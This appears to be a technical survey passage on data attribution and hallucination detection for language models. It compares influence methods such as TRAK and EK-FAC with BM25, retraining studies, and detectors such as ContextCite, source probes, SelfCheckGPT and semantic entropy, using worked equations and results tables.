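TRAK almost always found the right document when a fact appeared in only one, but it missed nearly all of them when the fact appeared in 50. Much of this drop seems to come from compression. TRAK normally reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and when it kept about 127,000, its recall with 50 documents fell only to 51%. Every influence method failed on the look-alikes.

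BM25 scored almost perfectly partly because of how the test was designed. Each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents, and the sorting rules also share distinctive words with their questions. Yu and colleagues say that future benchmarks should remove this shortcut. Still, the influence methods failed on documents that were obviously linked to the question.

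### Why well-learned facts get low scores

The cause lies in the loss that most methods use to compute a document's gradient. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)]. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are

cross-entropy: −1/p

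negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/[p(1 − p)].

The first is (1 − p) times the second. To get the gradient for the weights, we multiply both by the same quantity, ∇p, so

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds).

Suppose a training document says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. By the end of training, the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 there, so the factor is 0.01. The same document might contain an unpredictable word, such as the name of a minor official, to which the model gives a probability of 0.2, so the factor is 0.8, or 80 times as large. "Warsaw" barely affects the document's gradient because the model has learned the fact so well.

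The usual score makes this worse by averaging over all the tokens in a document. The documents about functions are around 240 tokens long, and only a few of those tokens state the fact, so they have little effect on the score.

TRAK computes its gradients from log-odds, which should avoid the problem, but then multiplies the score by 1 − p̄, which reintroduces it. In the test with look-alikes, this factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the real documents, which the model had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the look-alikes. TRAK therefore gave the look-alikes roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight and ranked one of them first for every question.

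Yu and colleagues' fix computes the documents' gradients with the negative log-odds as the loss, and scores each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one test with look-alikes and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 1%. Changing only the scoring raised it to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and changing both raised it to 100%.

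The repair raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all three tasks. The table shows the recall before and after, averaged over the number of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions | Functions with look-alikes | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7 → 100 | 0 → 99 | 4 → 31 |
| EK-FAC | 59 → 100 | 6 → 100 | 19 → 55 |
| TrackStar | 14 → 96 | 3 → 13 | 7 → 32 |

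The repair does not work for TRAK in its usual form, which is not one of the six. TRAK compresses whole documents and can't score single tokens, so the researchers could only drop the factor 1 − p̄. Even then, TRAK's recall on functions fell from 89% with one document per fact to 7% with 50. The sorting rules also remain hard for every influence method, perhaps because the evidence for a rule is spread over more of the document.

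These are small tests on answers one token long, and the models learned the facts in a short extra round of training. The right number of tokens to keep also varies between tasks, and someone tracing a real answer has no list of correct documents to use in choosing that number.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues then returned to FTRACE-TREX to test directly which training examples caused a model's answers. They took 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned during training on the benchmark. They used each method to select 11,522 training examples to remove, the same as the total number of examples that state any of the 50 facts. They then retrained the model without the selected examples, usually eight times, and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell.

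| How the researchers chose the examples to remove | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Gradient dot product, usual loss | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| TRAK, usual version | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds only | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
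| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |

This is the best evidence for Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues' argument. Removing every example that states the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points, while removing the examples selected by EK-FAC, most of which don't state the facts, lowered it by up to 44. BM25 would rank far above EK-FAC on a benchmark that counts fact-stating examples, but it ranks far below EK-FAC on one based on retraining.

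However, some of the influential examples are not specific to the 50 facts. Removing the examples chosen by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points. The examples seem partly to teach the model what kind of answer a question needs, such as a city for a question about a birthplace. They are causes of the answer "Warsaw", but a reader who asks where the model learned Curie's birthplace probably doesn't want a list of sentences about other people's birthplaces.

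The model kept most of the facts even after losing every example that states them, which is also odd. It was trained on a great deal of web text before this training, so it may already have learned many of the facts and needed the new examples mainly to learn how to fill in the blanks. If so, the true sources of those facts were in the earlier training data, which none of the methods searched.

### Training without chosen facts

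Sindlinger and colleagues avoided that problem by training models from scratch. For facts, they trained 356-million-parameter models, one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They tested facts from the BEAR benchmark, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, keeping only those whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer above every alternative (usually about 30) under three different phrasings.

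For every fact a model knew, the researchers deleted all sentences that mentioned both names in it. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. In the Wikipedia experiment, this removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2% of the corpus. They then trained a second model on what was left.

| | Wikipedia | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
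| Facts tested | 3,221 | 601 |
| Known by the full model | 659 | 113 |
| Still known after the deletion | 398 | 61 |
| Lost after the deletion | 261 | 52 |
| Known only after the deletion | 158 | 30 |

More than half of the known facts survived the deletion. The second model might have learned some of them from sentences that use a name the filter missed, or from the many remaining sentences about very common names. It might also have guessed some from related facts.

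The last row occurs because deleting sentences about Warsaw makes "Warsaw" a less likely answer to every question about capitals. "Prague" can then become the most likely answer for the Czech Republic, which the full model got wrong.

The researchers tested whether influence scores could identify the deleted sentences for the facts that the second model lost. For each fact, they scored a sample of about five million sentences, with that fact's own sentences added. A sentence's score was its influence on the right answer (such as "Paris is in France") minus its influence on a wrong one ("Paris is in Germany").

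At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the Wikipedia experiment and 35% did in the Common Corpus experiment, so most of the sentences in each list did not state the fact. These rates are still far better than chance, because sentences with both names were a tiny share of the candidates. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%, and some sentences belonged to both groups. The researchers attribute the fragments to the step that gives every gradient the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. A few sentences expressed the right relation but for something else, such as the capital of another country.

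BM25 did worse than the influence scores here, the reverse of the earlier results, but the comparison was unfair to it. The two sentences about Paris differ only in the country, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels the contribution of every word except "France" and "Germany". BM25 did substantially better without the subtraction.

The test itself may also partly explain the low scores for facts. The two models read their data in different orders, and the researchers trained only one of each, so some facts would have changed between "known" and "unknown" even without the deletion. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts were lost and 158 gained, so the deletion may not have caused many of the losses. In those cases, influence scores could not be expected to identify the deleted sentences.

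The results for grammar were clearer. The researchers deleted sentences containing one of four patterns, such as reflexive words like "himself". At the largest scale, accuracy on reflexives fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, about the same as guessing. K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns. Between 30% and 86% of its top ten sentences contained the right pattern, and many of the others were related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where matching the word is enough, but it was no better than K-FAC on the other three patterns.

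### Training on the answer instead

All the methods so far need a gradient for every training document. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the question and ask how training on the answer would affect the documents. They call the method DABGO.

Starting from the finished model, they take ten small training steps that make the answer more likely, which gives weights θ₋. Starting again from the same model, they take ten steps that make the answer less likely, which gives θ₊. A document's score is how much its loss differs between the two:

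| L(s, θ₋) − L(s, θ₊) |.

If an answer says that Curie was born in Warsaw, a page that states the same fact should become easier to predict under θ₋ and harder under θ₊. An unrelated page, such as a soup recipe, should remain about as easy to predict as before.

The method is closely related to the influence formula. Each step moves the weights by a small amount a in the direction F⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, q), where F is a simple stand-in for the Hessian. After one step each way, the score is approximately

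2a × | ∇L(θ*, s)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, q) |,

which is the influence formula with F in place of H, apart from the constant and the absolute value. The absolute value matters. A document that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely, although only the second is a causal source.

To compare methods, Berdoz and colleagues gave the model one extra training step on the top documents from each list and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. They did this for 25 answers from a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts.

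| Method | Change after the top document | Change after the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 134% | 78% |
| BM25 | 159% | 57% |
| TrackStar | 4% | 9% |
| Random documents | 2% | 9% |

DABGO beat BM25 on longer lists of documents but not on the single top document. TrackStar did barely better than chance, though the researchers left out the part of it that adapts to the query. The measure also favours DABGO, because it counts a rise and a fall in probability equally, as DABGO's score does. The measure tests the effect of seeing a document once more, which can differ from the effect of never having seen it.

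The researchers therefore also retrained a model without the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those of BM25, TrackStar or an embedding method. But this check covered only four passages of generated fiction, from a model trained on 2 million tokens of old books, so it doesn't show how well DABGO finds the causes of factual answers.

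DABGO needs two passes over the whole corpus for every answer, which Berdoz and colleagues call impractical for industrial models. TRAK and TrackStar instead use random compression, which lets a developer compute the compressed gradients once and reuse them for later questions.

### When no single document matters

For a well-known fact like Curie's birthplace, the joint effect of the pages that state it can be far larger than the sum of their separate effects. A small invented example shows how much larger. Suppose ten pages state a fact, and the probability of the right answer after training on m of them is

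1 − 0.99 × 0.5ᵐ.

The probability is 1% with no pages, about 50% with one and 99.9% with all ten. Removing one of the ten pages lowers the log probability by about 0.001, so the ten individual effects add up to about 0.01. But removing all ten at once lowers it by 4.6, more than 400 times as much.

An influence score estimates the effect of removing one page, so it would be close to zero for every page here. The scores would be correct estimates of that effect, but someone could wrongly conclude from them that the pages had nothing to do with the answer.

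A ranking can recover some of the lost information, because it depends only on the order of the scores. With the repaired scores, EK-FAC ranked all 50 documents about an invented function above thousands of others, though each one probably had little effect alone. But Yu and colleagues knew there were 50 documents to find. Someone looking at a ranked list of web pages about Curie doesn't know whether the relevant ones end at the tenth or the ten-thousandth. The order among near-identical pages is also mostly noise, so there is no reason to credit the top page more than the others.

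A ranked list works well for a developer tracing a rare mistake to one or two pages. The developer can then test the top candidates by reading them or retraining a small model. For a well-known fact, it would be more informative to name a group of documents and estimate their combined effect. Kandpal and colleagues measured such an effect in their deletion experiment. This approach takes one training run per group instead of one per document, but someone has to define the group first. Sindlinger and colleagues' results show that defining one is hard, since many facts survived the deletion of the sentences that seemed to teach them.

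A scheme that pays authors needs to assign a share to each document. If it paid each of the ten authors in the example in proportion to the effect of removing their page alone, they would together receive about 0.2% of the value that their pages jointly added. The Data Shapley method avoids this by averaging a document's effect over every possible selection of the other documents. It would give each page in the example a tenth of the joint effect, or 0.46. Calculating this exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the corpus, which takes far more computation than retraining once without each document.

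## Which detectors from retrieval systems still work

Influence scores require the model's weights and training corpus, and few people have both. Developers of retrieval systems often rely on less demanding tools called hallucination detectors, which flag answers that are false or that depart from the passages in the prompt. Whether such a detector works on closed-book answers depends mainly on what it takes as input.

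| What the detector does | What it needs | Does it work on a closed-book answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes parts of the passage and measures how the answer's probability changes | The passage and the model's token probabilities | No, because there is nothing to delete |
| Weighs the model's use of the passage against its use of memory | The passage and the model's internal states | Only the memory half, which is weak on its own |
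| Classifies the answer as coming from the passage or from memory | Hidden states | It runs, but the right label is always "memory" |
| Checks whether a passage supports the answer (an entailment checker) | The answer and a passage | Yes, once a search has found a passage |
| Compares several answers to the same question | The text of the answers | Yes |
| Predicts errors from hidden states | Hidden states, and answers marked right or wrong for training | Yes, but often poorly on new kinds of question |
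| Detects whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question | Hidden states | Yes |

### Deleting parts of the passage

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the sentences that led a model to its answer by rerunning the model with some of them missing. Suppose the prompt contains a passage of d sentences. ContextCite picks a random selection of them and measures the probability p that the model now gives to its original answer. After doing this for a number of selections, it fits the equation

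log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if the selection includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. It estimates how much the sentence raises the log-odds of the answer.

Usually only a handful of sentences matter, so fitting the weights with LASSO, a method that sets many of them to zero, reduces the number of runs needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

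For a closed-book answer, d is zero and only b remains, which is the log-odds of the answer and at best a rough measure of the model's confidence. ContextCite could delete words from the question instead, but this would only show which of those words the answer depends on. The closed-book equivalent of deleting a sentence is removing a training document, and the effect of that has to be measured by retraining or estimated with an influence score.

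*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens, such as a year or a name. The method stores each token of the passage with a numerical representation of the words before it. For each token of the answer, it looks up the most similar entries and credits those that help predict the token. Without a passage, the store is empty. A developer could fill it from the training corpus instead, but OLMo 2's corpus would need 4.6 trillion entries, and a match would not prove that the matching text caused the model to produce the token.

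When a system does retrieve, ContextCite can provide evidence that an answer came from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect every sentence of the retrieved passage to score low for such an answer. But low scores don't prove that the passage was irrelevant, because the model's own knowledge can mask the passage's effect.

### Weighing the passage against memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect answers that contradict or go beyond a correct passage. It uses two parts of each model layer. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the passage. The feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately, and researchers think it stores much of the model's factual knowledge.

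The *external context score* measures how much the answer uses the passage. For each token of the answer, the software finds the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head gives the most weight. It averages their hidden states and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's hidden state. A high score means the answer stays close in meaning to the passage text the head weights most.

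The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much the model uses its memory. It is the distance between the next-token probabilities computed from the hidden state just before the feed-forward network and those computed just after it. If the network raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 30% to 90%, the score is high.

With P for the parametric scores, E for the context scores, and α and β for positive weights fitted to data, an answer's hallucination score is

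α × (sum of P over selected layers) − β × (sum of E over selected heads).

Sun and colleagues also tested each half alone. The table shows the results on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against the passages. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

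| Model | Both scores | Context score only | Parametric score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.695 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.610 |

A closed-book answer has no passage, so E is undefined and only the weakest column is left. Even the figures in that column may not apply, because the models tested had passages in their prompts. In a retrieval system, a large contribution from memory is suspicious because the model is supposed to use the passage. Closed-book answers have to come from memory whether they are right or wrong, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the wrong ones draw on it more.

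The external context score also catches cases where the model finds the relevant information in a passage and then loses it, which can't happen without a passage. When Llama 2 gave a bad answer, its attention heads had focused on the right part of the text 77.5% of the time, so it had usually found the information. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later version that adds a measure of uncertainty, still depends on this score.

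### Telling reading from recall

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. Some researchers have trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, one prompt states that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, followed by a sentence about his citizenship for the model to complete. If the model writes "Japan", it used the prompt, and if it writes "the USA", it used its memory. The researchers discarded any other answer.

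The probe was trained on some types of fact and tested on others. It reached 87% accuracy on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, compared with 50% for guessing. Control probes trained on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, did no better than chance.

But every prompt in that experiment contains a contradiction, unlike most real prompts. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer argue that such a probe may detect how the model resolves a conflict rather than the source of its answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time.

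Passages were taken from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini chose up to three names from each. The target model was then asked for each name in three ways, without being shown the name. A name counted as known if the model got it right at least once.

For a known name, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention from the passage and added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model had to complete from memory. An unknown name stayed in the passage, so the model had to read it there. GPT-4o-mini removed a different name from these passages so that signs of editing would not reveal the label. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

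Their main probe first combines the hidden states h₁ to h_L from the model's L layers into a weighted average, and then applies a linear classifier:

h = α₁h₁ + … + α_L h_L

P(memory) = σ(w · h + b).

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The layer weights α add up to 1, and training sets them together with w and b. Most of the weight went to the middle and upper-middle layers.

The researchers also tried a probe that uses only the final layer and one that replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network. The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores across the three models for hidden states taken at two points in the answer.

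| Probe | First token of the answer | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Weighted layers, linear | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Weighted layers, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68. The wording therefore partly predicts the labels, but not well enough to explain the probes' results.

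Without further training, the linear probe was also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two outside sets of questions, SQuAD and WebQuestions. However, a probe could have done just as well by detecting only whether a question came with a passage, because every SQuAD question came with a passage containing the answer and no WebQuestions question came with one.

Brink and colleagues ruled out that explanation by pairing questions the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers "memory". Decoy passages, which contain the exact words of the answer in an unrelated context, were harder. An example would be a page about Warsaw's trams paired with a question about Marie Curie's birthplace. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the neural network's to 0.541, little better than guessing. The neural network had scored highest on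 AttriWiki, so it had probably learned to notice repeated words. Some decoys may also have helped the model answer, since the researchers did not check that each one was unrelated.

They also compared their linear probe with the earlier one on contradictory prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. Although it had never trained on contradictions, the new probe had a higher macro-F1 on all three models:

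| Model | Earlier probe | AttriWiki probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.640 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.757 | 0.793 |

The results varied by subject. On facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers, the new probe scored only 0.37 on Mistral and 0.54 on Llama. On Qwen it scored 0.63, well below the earlier probe's 0.76.

### What a source probe can show

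For a closed-book answer, the correct label is always "memory", so the probe adds no information. It gives the same label to a well-remembered fact and to a guess, and it does not identify a source document. A probe that did would need training examples for each document, and the model's hidden states would have to contain information about the source.

The probe could be more useful in a system that searches. It could reveal when a chatbot answered from memory and then cited a page it retrieved but did not use.

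Using the wrong source also makes errors more likely. In Brink and colleagues' tests, the error rate rose by about 30% when a model answered from memory but needed the passage, and by up to about 70% when it followed an irrelevant passage instead of its memory. But many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source, so correctly labeling the source doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

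The method requires access to the model's weights but needs little money or computing time. Adding Qwen to the study took $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and at most about 10 hours on one GPU. However, each model needs its own probe, and the method works less well on answers that don't centre on a name.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Some detectors never needed a passage. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, have the model answer the same question again and again, and check whether the new answers agree with the first. If the model has learned a fact well, it should repeat it. If it is guessing, the details should change. (Asking repeatedly who wrote a cited work applies the same idea to references.)

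In their experiments, the researchers generated 20 extra answers to each question. In one version, a language model judges whether each extra answer supports a given sentence of the first one. The sentence's score is

S = (x₁ + … + x₂₀) / 20,

where xₙ is 0 if answer n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear reply. If 13 of the 20 support the sentence and seven don't, the score is 0.35. Another version uses an entailment checker as the judge. The extra answers take the place of the retrieved passage, but they come from the same model, so they can repeat its mistakes.

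In a test on 238 encyclopaedia-style articles by GPT-3, mostly about people, SelfCheckGPT was considerably better at finding false sentences than methods based on token probabilities. However, all 1,908 sentences were labelled by hand, and 73% contained an error. With a newer model that makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false alarms.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn et al., 2023) introduced a more formal version of this idea, called semantic entropy. It groups answers by meaning, then measures how widely probability is spread over the groups. Entropy computed over exact wordings would count "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" as different outcomes, so a model could look uncertain just because it phrases the same answer in different ways.

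Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, take ten answers to each question. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over the groups c. In the full version, P(c) comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. In the simpler "discrete" version, it is the share of answers in the group, so anyone who can send the model questions can compute it.

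Suppose that eight of ten answers say Curie was born in Warsaw, one says Kraków and one says Paris. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers say Warsaw, P(c) is 1 for the only group, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, the researchers divide by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be about 0.28 for the 8–1–1 split.

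The entropy describes the model's uncertainty about the question, so it would be 0.64 whether the user saw one of the eight answers that say Warsaw or the one that says Paris. SelfCheckGPT would give the Paris answer a worse score, because the other answers don't support it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the full version on closed-book answers to five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple maths problems. They left out any passages that came with the questions. The table gives the average AUROC over six open models.

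| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained to predict errors | 0.687 |

Some of the mistakes came from the grouping step. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate groups, so it wrongly flagged the question as uncertain.

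For longer texts, the researchers split each one into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of the model's replies. They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The discrete version of the entropy measure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer every question several times, and the software then has to compare the answers using entailment checks. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute by using a probe to estimate the entropy from hidden states. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with distances between embeddings, but the model still has to produce several answers.

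### Confident errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such errors, which may arise when the training data repeat a mistake.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors on facts the models knew. They took closed-book questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They put each question in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

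The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

When the researchers repeated the test with another prompt, the same questions tended to cause confident errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 16.7%, compared with 2.7% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. *HACK* (2025) reports even more confident errors at a lower sampling temperature, as we would expect, since lowering the temperature makes a model's answers less varied and so reduces their entropy.

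Post-training seems to make models more certain of their wrong answers. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was at least as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter one.

The 10% to 40% range covers only cases where the model knew the fact but a change of prompt made it answer wrongly. Simhi and colleagues left out questions for which the model had learned a wrong answer, and semantic entropy would presumably miss many errors on those questions too.

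### Hidden states show recall better than truth

A probe can also learn to predict errors directly. The developer collects a model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and trains a classifier on the hidden states. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question, so it is much faster than semantic entropy.

Such a probe may not work on new kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues' error probe did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no examples of errors, so it doesn't have this problem.

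Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly show whether a model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true. They gave two open models 12,293 unfinished sentences about Wikidata facts, with no passages, and divided the wrong answers into two types.

An *associated* error draws on what the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. An *unassociated* error does not depend much on the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace because it is a plausible city.

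To tell associated errors from other errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

On Llama 3, existing detectors identified unassociated errors well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) and associated errors poorly (0.48 to 0.69). Part of this gap may come from how the researchers defined the types, since an associated error has to depend on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer does. But associated errors and correct answers also looked alike in other tests, such as when the researchers disrupted other parts of the model.

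The models made more associated errors about famous subjects. The table breaks down Llama 3's answers for the least and most popular groups of subjects, with popularity measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

| Answer | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of the mistakes about obscure subjects and 29% of those about popular ones, so detectors may miss more of the errors on the subjects people ask about most.

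Training a model to decline to answer had the same weakness. A model trained on unassociated errors declined 82% of test questions of the same kind, but a model trained on associated errors declined only 33% of test questions of that kind.

### Features that mark familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside a model that show whether it recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

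They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, the researchers computed

share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

They did this separately for each of the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest, so that it had to work for all of them. They picked a feature for known names the same way. The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent Beatles song. It was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

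To test whether these features affect the answers, the researchers turned them up. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the smaller chat version of Gemma 2 declined to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature turned up, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

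A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. "Marie Curie" would presumably activate the known-name feature whether the question was about her birthplace or the violets in her laboratory. The feature should therefore help most with questions about obscure people and least with wrong but associated details about famous ones. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers.

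### Choosing which answers to check

None of these signals can provide a source. Suppose one model learned Curie's birthplace from a biography and another learned it from school worksheets. If both answer "Warsaw" ten times out of ten, both have a semantic entropy of zero, even though their causal sources differ. The score also doesn't give the reader supporting evidence, such as a letter or page that mentions the violets, even if all ten answers agree about them.

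Farquhar and colleagues suggest that when the entropy is high, a system could decline to answer, warn the user, or search for more information. Someone using post-hoc retrieval could also check the least certain claims first, which would save time on a long answer.

When a system declines to answer, it withholds some correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the biography test, discrete semantic entropy gave the most accurate results when the system rejected less than 20% of the claims. Above 20%, asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true did slightly better.

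The right threshold for disagreement depends on how much harm an error could do. A medical chatbot might search whenever two answers out of ten disagree with the rest, while a quiz app might allow more disagreement. Users can compare repeated answers themselves, starting a new conversation each time so that the model doesn't copy its earlier reply.

The tests of confident errors used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they don't show how common such errors are in the strongest current models. It is also worth checking some of the answers that look safe by these scores, because confident errors will be among them.
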